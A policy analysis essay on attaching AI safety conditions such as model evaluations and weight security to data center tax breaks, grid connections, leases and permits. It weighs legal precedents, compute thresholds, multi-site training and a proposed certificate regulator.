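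Texas is a better test because lawmakers there adopted the terms the industry had warned about. In May 2025 Walt Baum, who leads a group of power plant owners, told Texas lawmakers that Senate Bill 6 might be making data center developers hesitant and that other states were getting more of the new announcements, Spotlight PA (2025) reports. The legislature passed the bill anyway, including the rules on cutting off large loads in an emergency. That November, Google announced a $40 billion project in Texas, with new campuses in two rural counties. Requests to connect to the Texas grid kept growing, although many of the projects may never be built. Texas also kept its sales tax exemption, which costs the state more than $1 billion a year according to Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*. Developers may therefore have accepted the new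 rules partly because Texas was still cheap.

AEP Ohio's stricter tariff seems to have led some developers to generate their own power rather than leave the state. As of early December, there also seems to be no clear case of a developer moving a project because of the 2026 tax changes, though it is too early to expect many. Most of the changes are less than a year old, and most leave existing deals alone, so a developer halfway through construction has little reason to move. If the changes do deter developers, the effect will be in sites they never choose, which are hard to count.

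The companies' behavior suggests that states have gained bargaining power. In October 2026, when data centers were a major election issue, the largest technology companies were promising to take fewer tax breaks, keep fewer secrets or pay host communities more, according to Associated Press' *Facing Pushback on Data Centers, Tech Giants are Promising Hosts More Money* (2026). Companies that could easily go elsewhere would have less reason to make such offers.

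Developers might also go abroad, but there is little evidence for this. James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, said in Iowa in June 2026 that unnecessary regulation of data centers would put the United States back in competition with other countries, but he gave no example in the remark that Smart Industry quotes. By BloombergNEF's count, nearly 90% of the on-site gas power planned for data centers worldwide is in the United States, which is evidence against a move abroad. A developer trying to avoid one state's condition could also try the 49 other states first.

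### Attaching a safety condition to a tax break

A condition on a tax break avoids many of the legal problems that a permit condition would raise. A developer can turn down the exemption, pay the tax and build, so it would be hard to challenge the condition under the Supreme Court's tests for permit conditions. A legislature can also write the condition into the tax law, which removes the question of whether a utility commission or an air agency has authority over AI.

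Federal law still limits the terms a state can attach to tax relief. In *New Energy Co. of Indiana v. Limbach* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio tax credit that discriminated against ethanol from some other states, and rejected the argument that Ohio was acting as a participant in the market. A state that grants tax relief is therefore acting as a government, and has less freedom to set terms than it would as a landlord. A term that covered models trained in other states would be the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it, might also block a term that required outside audits, though a court would have to decide whether a bargain that the developer could decline counts as an obligation.

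States already attach conditions to their tax breaks. Harpel (2026), a consultant who advised Oregon, says the usual ones are minimum investment and jobs, and sometimes wages. Pennsylvania requires $75 million in new spending and 25 jobs in counties with fewer than 250,000 people, and $100 million and 45 jobs in larger ones. Nevada gives a ten-year abatement for ten jobs and a 20-year abatement for 50, according to NAIOP, a commercial real estate association.

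Job requirements suit data centers poorly because even a large one needs few workers once it is running. Washington's legislative auditors found in *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) that a tax exemption for urban data centers had saved companies about $42.4 million, and that the companies reported adding 53 family-wage jobs. That is about $800,000 per job, not counting the nearly 300 temporary construction jobs the work also supported.

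Newer proposals deal with power and water. Virginia's House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption only for data centers that met clean energy standards. Pennsylvania now offers fast-tracked state permits to developers that pay for their own power and meet its standards on clean power, transparency, workforce training and community impact. Developers probably value faster permits more than a tax cut.

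None of these conditions concerns AI models. NAIOP says states often attach "security mandates" to incentives but doesn't say what they cover. The mandates are more likely to require fences and guards than protection for model weights. Advocates haven't proposed conditions on models either. The AI Now Institute's conditions for federal support cover wages, stock buybacks and diesel generators, but not model testing.

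The AI Now Institute describes a useful precedent in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. Companies that take the subsidy may not do certain joint research or licensing with "foreign entities of concern," and the government can recover up to the full amount from a company that breaks this rule. A state could similarly require developers that fail to meet a security standard for model weights to repay their tax savings.

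How a state grants a tax break would affect how well it could enforce such a term. Until 2021, Pennsylvania made companies pay the sales tax and then apply for a refund, which would let the state hold the money until a developer showed that it met the condition. Pennsylvania now forgives the tax at the point of purchase, so it would have to sue for repayment. Its revenue department told WPSU that it has no direct way to track the lost revenue.

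Tax breaks also reach companies that a land or air permit would miss. The company that buys the servers claims the exemption, and in Washington, tenants claimed six of the ten certificates for urban data centers. At a campus like Abilene, a tax condition would probably reach the company that bought the chips, but not an AI developer that only rented computing time from it. In Virginia, five companies received 82% of the tax benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a policy research group, so a single condition could bind most of the industry there.

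The value of a tax exemption limits the conditions a state can attach to it. Amazon reported $561 million in exemptions in Indiana in 2025, which implies about $8 billion of purchases that year at the state's 7% sales tax rate. Reporting planned training runs or admitting evaluators would cost a small fraction of the $561 million, so a developer would almost certainly accept those terms rather than lose the exemption. But if a neighboring state offers the same exemption without them, the first state can insist on its terms only to the extent that it has better power or land.

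Congress could stop states from outbidding one another for data centers. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, has introduced a bill that would tax data centers on the full value of any state or local incentive. The bill would end the bidding by making the incentives worthless, so states could no longer offer them in exchange for safety conditions.

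### Amazon's bargain in Indiana

Indiana exempted Amazon's eligible purchases for its New Carlisle campus from sales tax for 50 years. Amazon announced the campus in April 2024 as an $11 billion investment, and Anthropic now trains frontier models there. Officials describe the state's incentives as necessary to win projects, but no rival state's offer for New Carlisle seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether Indiana outbid another state or gave a tax break to a company that had already chosen the site.

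The tax break didn't guarantee that Amazon could expand its campus, and St. Joseph County planners voted against the expansion. The local board could still bargain because it controlled the land, but the state had already committed to the tax break for 50 years. Smith and Bonilla Muñiz report that most of Indiana's exemptions run for 25 to 50 years. If the state had granted the exemption for five years at a time, it could have asked for new terms at each renewal, including terms about AI that nobody thought to request in 2024.

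## Would conditions on power or land reach frontier training runs?

Even if a state wrote a safety condition that survived in court and drove nobody away, the condition would still have to cover the right data centers and bind the company that trains the models, for as long as it trains them. Approvals for power and land do this badly, partly because grid and permit rules set their thresholds in megawatts, while laws about AI models usually set theirs in operations, the individual calculations that go into training.

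### From megawatts to operations

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The time a site needs to reach that total depends on four steps:

1. Divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including cooling, to get the number of chips.
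2. Multiply by the operations each chip can perform per second.
3. Multiply by utilization, the share of that top speed the training run achieves in practice.
4. Divide 10^26 by the result.

A 20 MW site would hold about 14,300 chips that each need 1.4 kW and perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the figures for Nvidia's H100 from 2022. At 40% utilization, the chips would perform 5.7 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^26 operations in about 200 days.

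Newer chips do more computation per watt. Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the campus's computing equipment at 636 MW and 1.52 × 10^21 operations per second. If cooling and other overhead add 20%, each megawatt the site draws supports about 2 × 10^18 operations per second. That speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which uses less precise numbers and runs about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed for the H100. SB 53 doesn't specify which precision counts, so the table gives both.

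| Site power | H100-type chips, 16-bit | Fairwater's chips, 16-bit | Fairwater's chips, 8-bit | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | About 200 days | 145 days | 73 days | The Energy Department's 2025 proposal; the Sanders bill |
| 50 MW | 81 days | 58 days | 29 days | FERC's June 2026 orders; New York's pause |
| 75 MW | 54 days | 39 days | 19 days | Texas Senate Bill 6 |
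| 100 MW | 41 days | 29 days | 15 days | Trump's order on faster permits |
| 1 GW | 4 days | 3 days | 1.5 days | None |

These times assume one run uses the whole site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses 30% utilization, which would make every time in the table a third longer.

With Fairwater's chips, a 19 MW site could pass 10^26 operations in about five months without reaching any of the legal thresholds. A 49 MW site could do it in two months and stay outside FERC's and Texas's rules. A 20 MW power threshold would come closest to matching SB 53, but lawmakers would have to lower it as chips improved.

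But 10^26 operations is now well below the frontier. According to a comparison by Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, the most of any run known at the time. Finishing that run in 100 days would take about 145 MW of Fairwater's chips at 16-bit precision, or 73 MW at 8-bit. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest runs will need 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Any of the thresholds would cover a campus that size, along with a great many other sites.

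### Sites that only serve users

FERC's 50 MW threshold applies to steel mills and to data centers that host websites. The rack and cooling test in the Sanders bill excludes most of these, but it can't separate sites that train models from sites that run finished models for users, because both need dense racks of the same chips.

Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, shows how hard it is to tell what a data center is used for from its equipment. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's computing capacity, more than 300 MW and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* presents the deal as a way to serve more Claude subscribers. Yet if each chip only matched an H100, the site could perform 10^26 operations in about two weeks. Anthropic could switch some of that capacity to training without asking a utility or an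 air regulator for permission.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that lets the company move different AI jobs among its Fairwater sites to keep the chips busy. Training has also become harder to tell apart from serving users. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the ones that score well, and producing them uses the chips much as answering a customer does. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 total, but its definition doesn't mention the computing a developer uses to have one model write training data for another.

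The effect of applying a rule to sites that only serve users depends on the condition it imposes. A security standard for model weights makes sense there, since the weights have to be on the site's computers for the model to run. Requiring approval before large training runs would be pointless there. An order to shed power would cut off users without stopping any training, unless the developer had moved some training to the site.

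### One run across several sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several sites. In the simplest method, data parallelism, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a different share of the training data. After each batch, the sites exchange the adjustments they have calculated, combine them and update every copy in the same way. The chips may have to wait during the exchange, so a slow exchange can slow training.

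Epoch AI estimated what it would take to spread a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity and linked by 4,800 km of fiber. Each batch would take about five seconds to process. With enough fiber, the sites could exchange results in about 0.22 seconds, including 0.024 seconds of signal travel time, so the run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

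This is a calculation, but there are smaller precedents. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data center buildings, and that Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has linked the Atlanta campus to one in Wisconsin so that both can work on the same job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for spreading out, and the company's Azure technology chief says training now needs "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that." The announcement promotes a product and names no model trained across both sites.

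The main problem for regulators is that each would have authority over only part of the run. The sites would be large enough to notice, since even the smallest in Epoch AI's plan is 300 MW, four times the Texas threshold. But if six states each required approval for any run above 10^26 operations at a site within their borders, a developer could divide a run the size of Grok 4's evenly among six sites, one in each state, and each would perform only about 8 × 10^25 operations. To prevent this, the condition would have to count all the computing that went into the model, wherever it happened. Even then, if one state cut the power to its site, the other sites could continue the run more slowly.

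A developer could also split a run to stay under a power threshold. Two 15 MW sites with Fairwater's chips could together reach 10^26 operations in about 100 days, and eight 19 MW sites could match Grok 4's training compute. The Sanders bill's rule on connected sites probably wouldn't prevent this, because "connected" follows "contiguous" and "adjacent" in the text, which suggests it means joined land rather than sites linked by a fiber cable between Georgia and Wisconsin. The bill's other test, which has no minimum size, might still cover such sites.

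Splitting a training run across sites would be difficult, though. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a split run has more points of failure, needs more engineering and requires permits in several places. Frontier developers are also unlikely to do without large sites altogether. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that networks of scattered computers on the ordinary internet are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes a worry about a later stage, when governments could no longer track who has enough computing power by looking for enormous data centers.

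Splitting a training run across sites now weakens the effect of a refusal. Epoch AI concludes that utilities that won't or can't supply several gigawatts at one site are unlikely to hold back AI development, because the developer can take a few hundred megawatts from each of several others.

### The permit holder and the AI developer

Colossus 1 also shows that the permit holder and the AI developer can be different companies. CTC Property, an xAI subsidiary, applied for the turbines' air permit in January 2025 (Hardiman, 2025, *XAI plans to use natural gas turbines long-term*). CTC also applied for a state permit to run a wastewater recycling plant for the site (Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation, 2025, *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025*).

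When the county issued the air permit in July 2025, a condition on CTC might have reached the training runs, since its parent company, xAI, also trained the models. Ten months later, the company using the computers was Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. A change in who uses the computers doesn't require a new air permit. If the county had made CTC report who would train what at the site, the report would have covered Grok but not Claude. If it had made CTC admit independent evaluators, CTC could have let them into the building but couldn't have given them access to Claude.

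The company using a data center can also change again quickly. Anthropic will pay SpaceX, which now owns xAI, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus data centers, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing to sell shares to the public (quoted in Willison, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion over the full term (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it filed, so two rival AI developers could be using one campus under a single set of permits.

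Anthropic doesn't depend on Memphis. It has agreements for up to 5 GW with Amazon and 5 GW with Google and Broadcom, as well as deals with Microsoft and the data center company Fluidstack, and it trains and runs Claude on three kinds of chip. A company like that could avoid a condition at one campus by scheduling the training run at another, without anyone having to build in a different state.

Fairwater Atlanta involves a longer chain of companies. The data center developer QTS built it, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI probably uses them. Two more buildings were under construction there in May 2026, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether Microsoft would rent them.

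A regulator could try to reach developers who rent computers at a site by requiring the permit holder to write the condition into every rental contract. That requirement would depend on the same doubtful authority over AI as the condition itself. SB 53 avoids this problem because its duties fall on whoever trains the model, regardless of which chips they use or who owns the site.

### Approvals come before the models

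Crews began clearing land for Fairwater Atlanta in April 2023, almost a year before Nvidia announced the Blackwell chips. The first two buildings were running by October 2025. An official who approved the project at the start could not have known which models a company would train there, or how capable they would be. Grid approvals can take even longer. Epoch AI puts the wait at more than 55 months for connection requests above 200 MW.

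Once it opens, a gigawatt site with Fairwater's chips could perform 10^26 operations more than 100 times in a year, so a condition tied to the model that the developer described in its application would be out of date within months. Most of the rules, including FERC's and Texas's, cover only new sites, but a developer can also replace the chips in an old building. Replacing H100s with Fairwater's chips provides about 40% more computing for the same power at 16-bit precision. If the site's peak demand doesn't rise, the grid operator has little reason to review it again.

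Some approvals come up for review, such as air operating permits, which last at most five years. A utility can also ask its commission to change a tariff that already applies to connected customers, although AEP Ohio's new data center terms did not apply to existing sites. An old campus may therefore still face new conditions, but only on subjects over which the regulator has authority.

A federal lease fits the problem better, because the government can enforce its terms until the lease ends, possibly decades later. The evaluation term in Biden's 2025 order would still have applied if a site switched from training models to serving users, because it wasn't limited to models trained there. It also covered models developed "in the course of work performed on the site," which could plausibly include a model only partly trained there.

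Lease terms can still go out of date. The order directed the AI Safety Institute to keep developing security guidelines for frontier training, but didn't specify whether existing tenants would have to follow new ones. A landlord normally can't change a lease without the tenant's agreement, so the lease would need to require the tenant to meet the current guidelines and to get the government's consent before a new AI company moved in.

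Private landlords can write such terms too. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, posted after the Anthropic deal that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." It is unclear whether the contract contains that right. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX wouldn't need to show any harm to use the 90-day clause.

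## Should AI safety rules be attached to infrastructure approvals?

A developer can split a training run among several states, and an air permit office has no way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Some advocates want to attach AI safety rules to infrastructure approvals anyway, because they expect Congress to take a long time to pass anything better. Some of their critics are just as worried about AI.

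### Why use power and land?

AI developers can't easily hide a frontier campus. Andy Masley, a blogger known for correcting exaggerated claims about data centers' environmental effects, thinks the campaign against data centers probably does nothing for AI safety and may harm it. But he also worries about advanced AI, and he thinks governments are lucky that frontier models need a small number of enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat. He guesses that frontier training happens at about a dozen of them. An agency could inspect a dozen campuses, but it would struggle to track the same computing across thousands of ordinary buildings.

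The approvals also already exist, so a county board can refuse a rezoning next month under laws it has used for decades, whereas a new AI regulator would need a statute, a budget and staff. Federal law offers little in the meantime, since government testing of frontier models before release is voluntary. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders presents his national moratorium as a way to give democracy a chance to catch up. The office also notes that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, have said they would support slowing down if their rivals abroad did too. Under a national halt, at least no American developer would have to slow down alone.

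Data centers also matter to voters. In November, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to an exit poll cited in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Some writers want AI safety advocates to build on this concern. The Guardian (2026) published an argument that blocking construction gives ordinary people leverage to demand safety rules. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticizes the movement for sounding the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal.

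*Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (Clare, 2023) draws a lesson from opponents of new housing, who rarely campaign against houses outright. They ask for conditions that are hard to argue with, such as affordability, a design that suits the neighborhood and protection for birds. The equivalent for AI would be to support a data center campus if its developer tests its models and secures the weights. Others would add a clause about untested models to a county's data center ban. They would accept a state challenge, because the dispute would get residents asking what an untested model is.

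Most members of an alliance to attach AI safety rules to infrastructure approvals would have other priorities. About 33 restrictive ballot measures passed in November, mainly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium on buildup* (2026) reports that when House Democrats gathered that month to support the Sanders bill, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine spoke about energy prices, the grid, air and water. Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that hosted the event, emphasized energy bills in the title of its endorsement, *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026).

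Even groups that care about AI's harms tend to keep AI rules separate from infrastructure approvals. AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) gives organizers more than 120 pages of possible demands. One is that cities ban algorithmic rent-setting, but through a separate law rather than a term in a data center's permit. If a developer offered a local coalition lower electricity bills and quieter fans, most members would be satisfied, and they would probably give up a term on model testing first.

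### What could go wrong?

A utility commission employs engineers, accountants and lawyers, who are unlikely to know whether a developer's test of an AI model's hacking skill is any good. The commission would have to hire people who could judge such tests or accept whatever the developer submitted. Accepting it could be worse than having no condition, because the developer could then tell the public that the state had approved its safety testing.

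A lawsuit over the safety term could also delay the rest of an order. Suppose Ohio's commission had added model evaluations to AEP Ohio's data center tariff. A developer could have appealed, leaving households unsure whether the minimum payments that protect them would last. The commission could make the term severable, so the rest of the order would survive if a court struck the term down. But its staff would still spend months defending a rule outside their field.

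A halt on new data centers avoids the need for expertise, but existing ones keep running. Some critics of the Sanders bill who fear AI catastrophe expect developers to respond by getting more research out of the chips they already have. They guess that a one-year freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. Masley thinks state bans do far less. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked projects elsewhere. In Masley's view, restrictions on new sites mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users while the dangerous training runs continue.

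A halt could matter more than these estimates suggest if it covered Texas or lasted several years nationwide. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an opinion piece by Heffernan that is hostile to moratoria, cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that nearly 30% of the US data center capacity due online in 2028 will be in Texas. A ban there would therefore delay much more capacity than a ban in an average state. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will need several times the power of any site now operating. Developers would find it very hard to reach that scale under a national freeze of several years. Masley himself says that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy.

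Masley also says he knows of no local refusal that has affected a frontier training campus. The St. Joseph County vote against expanding Amazon's campus is a partial exception, but other evidence supports his broader point. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued the township of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let the project go ahead, according to Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). The same piece describes opposition as most successful against speculative projects that might never have been built anyway.

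Other objections are political. Masley imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent a catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who had backed a moratorium could then claim to have dealt with the problem, making a later bill on frontier models look unnecessary.

Some safety advocates also fear that the public will come to see their cause as left-wing environmentalism. The House version of the Sanders bill has 20 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to Heffernan. Opposition to data centers extends beyond Democrats. Besides Josh Hawley, Republican Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would "certainly support" local moratoria, Newsweek reports. But legislation on the models themselves already has support in both parties. Crowell & Moring counts 11 cosponsors from both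 parties for the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Advocates who tied their cause to a halt on construction would risk some of that support.

Masley also worries about honesty. He objects to popular claims that data centers are destroying local water supplies, and he thinks people who make startling claims about AI have to be careful with simple facts, or listeners will assume that their argument about catastrophe is equally careless. He knows of no AI safety group that spreads the bad statistics. Advocates could join local campaigns and talk only about documented problems, such as xAI's unpermitted turbines, but they couldn't control what their allies said at the same hearing.

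Brookings argues that a pause is no substitute for oversight. It says officials have to use the time to collect data, require disclosure and bring legislators, companies and residents together, or the same dispute will return when the pause ends. New York's halt illustrates the problem for AI safety, because officials will learn a lot about cooling systems but nothing about AI models from the study that will end it.

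*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, warns that a moratorium on building data centers would probably worsen the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop. A freeze could make data centers scarce, which would let the owners of existing ones charge more. Anthropic already rents computers from SpaceX, a competitor, and would have fewer alternatives if nobody could build. This objection applies less to a safety condition, since a new company that met the condition could still build.

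Omaar (2026), in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, argues that the bill combines worries about existential risk, household costs and jobs, none of which would lead to a construction halt if pursued in good faith. This is persuasive about household costs, which a tariff can address directly, but less so about existential risk, because someone who thinks that larger models are becoming dangerous has a straightforward reason to limit the computing power used to produce them.

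### Three earlier attempts to borrow leverage

Governments have often used funding or approvals to get things that the underlying program wasn't set up to provide. Three American examples had quite different results.

In 1984 Congress wanted a national drinking age of 21 but may not have had the power to impose one directly. Instead, it withheld part of the federal highway money, 5% at first, from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Supreme Court upheld the condition 7–2. The majority found it directly related to safe interstate travel, one of the main purposes of highway spending, because young people were driving to neighboring states to drink. It also considered the loss of 5% a mild inducement that still left states a choice.

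Every state had adopted the higher age by 1988. The effect on road deaths is less certain. Federal safety officials credit drinking-age laws with saving hundreds of lives a year. But Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum, in *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?* (2009), found that the benefit came mainly from states that had raised the age before Congress pressed them. Similarly, an AI company that admitted evaluators only to get a power connection might give them as little access as the rule allowed.

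*Dole* also offers limited support to a utility commission. Congress wrote the condition in that case, and a state could avoid it by giving up the money. A condition that a commission added on its own would have neither advantage.

The second example is the CHIPS and Science Act, which gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidize chip factories. In 2023 the department announced that companies seeking more than $150 million would have to submit a plan for affordable child care for their workers. The act called for investment in workers but didn't mention child care. Officials linked the condition to the program by arguing that the factories couldn't hire enough people without child care. Critics replied that a program meant to build factories quickly was taking on too many other goals.

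Some companies responded to the rule, including Intel, which promised higher reimbursements for backup child care. But nobody seems to have measured how much extra care the rule produced or whether it delayed any factory. The AI Now Institute, which favors strong conditions on subsidies, reports that many of the act's conditions weren't legally binding and that officials rolled them back. A later administration can also give up binding terms. When the government converted Intel's grants into shares in 2025, it dropped its right to recover $2.2 billion it had already paid.

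The third example is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to approve the transfer of broadcast licenses in a merger and asks whether the transfer serves the public interest. When Comcast took control of NBCUniversal in 2011, it promised cheap broadband for low-income households. It also agreed to follow the FCC's net neutrality rules, which required equal treatment of internet traffic, even if a court struck them down. A court struck down the main rules in 2014, but Comcast stayed bound until 2018. It also kept offering the cheap broadband plan after it no longer had to. But the FCC had to police the agreement. In 2012 Comcast paid $800,000 to settle an investigation into how it had marketed another service it had promised to offer.

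The same approval power has since served very different aims. In July 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, after Skydance promised to have no diversity programs and to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS News. Safety advocates should take this example seriously, because if one administration made model evaluations a condition of power connections, the next could use the same leverage to influence what a model tells people about politics.

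In both mergers the companies offered the terms as commitments, so no court decided whether the FCC could have ordered them. A utility settlement with AI terms would avoid the limits on the utility commission's authority in the same way, but it would also remove a check on officials who wanted worse terms.

### A certificate from an AI regulator

Dividing the work could keep the leverage without asking utilities to judge models. Section 401 of the Clean Water Act divides work this way between federal agencies and states. A company that needs a federal permit for a project that may discharge into protected waters must first ask the state to certify that the discharge will meet state water quality rules. The state can grant the certificate, attach conditions, refuse it or waive its role. If the state refuses, the federal agency can't issue the permit, even if it disagrees.

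In 2016, New York refused a certificate for the Constitution Pipeline, a gas line that FERC had approved. FERC ruled three years later that the state had lost its authority to refuse by taking too long, but the developer still abandoned the project in 2020.

New York also has a simpler version of this idea. Its building departments can't issue a construction permit until the builder shows proof of workers' compensation insurance. The clerk checks the document and doesn't need to know about insurance.

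For AI, Congress or a state legislature would set up a regulator to decide whether a developer adequately protects its model weights and tests its models. The utility or permit office would only check that the regulator had issued a certificate, without having to read any safety reports. At Abilene, OpenAI would apply to the regulator for the certificate. Crusoe would then give the certificate number to AEP Texas, which would look it up before supplying power to the next building.

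The statute would have to settle several questions:

- Who needs the certificate? It should be the company that trains the models, and the campus operator should need one on file for each company that rents a large share of the computers. Otherwise a change like the one at Colossus 1, from xAI to Anthropic, would go unchecked.
- Which approvals depend on it? If only grid connections did, an off-grid campus would escape. The statute could also cover construction permits and large gas connections.
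- What may the regulator consider? The statute should name the subjects, such as weight security and testing for particular dangers. A general public interest standard would invite the uses the FCC has made of its own.
- What happens if the regulator misses its deadline? Under section 401, a state that doesn't act within a reasonable time, at most a year, loses its say. With that rule, an administration that disliked AI regulation could leave the office empty and let every developer through. If silence meant refusal, the same empty office would create a moratorium.
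- What happens after the campus opens? A certificate that nobody can withdraw loses its force once the power is on. The statute would need to require renewal, say who can order the campus to shed power, set a notice period and cover on-site generators.
- Whom does the developer sue? It should be the regulator, and the law should protect a utility that relied on the regulator's list.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, shows the danger of making the end of a pause depend on a new agency. According to Heffernan, it would pause the training and modification of any AI system trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Whoever controlled hiring at the department could decide how long the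 pause lasted.

A well-drafted certificate statute would answer most of the legal objections to a condition that a regulator adds on its own, as this reading of the earlier cases suggests:

| Objection | What the statute changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The body has no authority over AI (*NAACP v. Federal Power Commission*) | Lawmakers openly give the authority to a specialist regulator | The regulator must stay within the subjects listed |
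| Major questions doctrine | Congress supplies the clear authorization that the doctrine demands | An executive order alone would not be enough |
| Duty to serve and undue discrimination | A certificate becomes a lawful condition of service | A state can change its own retail rules, but only Congress can change the Federal Power Act |
| The condition is unrelated to the project's harm | The regulator judges the model's risks, so nobody has to link them to wires or exhaust | Developers may still bring takings claims over inspections or trade secrets |
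| Federal law overrides state AI rules | A federal certificate avoids the problem | The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably block a state certificate that required outside audits |
| Burden on interstate commerce | A state can limit the certificate to models trained at campuses within its borders | Models trained elsewhere would escape |

The certificate would add to developers' delays. If the regulator took six months and the developer could apply only after finishing its grid study, the campus might open half a year late for reasons unrelated to danger. Letting the developer apply at the start would avoid most of this delay, but the regulator would be judging the company's general practices because the models wouldn't exist yet. It could check security then but would have to test the models later.

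### Regulating the developer directly

A legislature that could pass a certificate law could also regulate AI developers without involving utilities. California's SB 53 does this, as does Illinois's SB 315, which relies mainly on audits. Such laws still apply to a company that splits a training run among several sites or leaves the grid. They also let grid engineers focus on running the grid.

However, withholding power could be a much stronger penalty than the fines in such laws. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Based on Cleanview's estimate of AI data center revenue, a 500 MW campus serving customers could bring in roughly $14 million to $16 million a day. Opening it a day late could therefore cost more than the maximum fines for a dozen violations.

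Lawmakers could also raise the fines or let a regulator order the developer itself to stop. Crowell & Moring describes several related federal proposals. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Such an order would apply even to an off-grid campus, which a utility can't disconnect. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models, which could supply the judgment that a certificate needs.

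None of these federal proposals is law, and a president who opposes mandatory AI rules can veto them, or a federal certificate, until January 2029. Advocates might therefore try to add the certificate to an infrastructure bill that is already moving. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 9 the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct FERC to protect electricity customers from data center costs. Senators could still propose an amendment creating a certificate for frontier campuses. But the bill has that much support because it deals with permits and electricity costs, so its sponsors would have good reason to refuse an amendment that might lose votes.

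States have more room to act for now. A state that already has an AI safety law could add the certificate with a short amendment requiring utilities and permit offices to check a list kept by its regulator. A state without such a law would first have to create a regulator, because utilities and permit offices would otherwise have no list to check.
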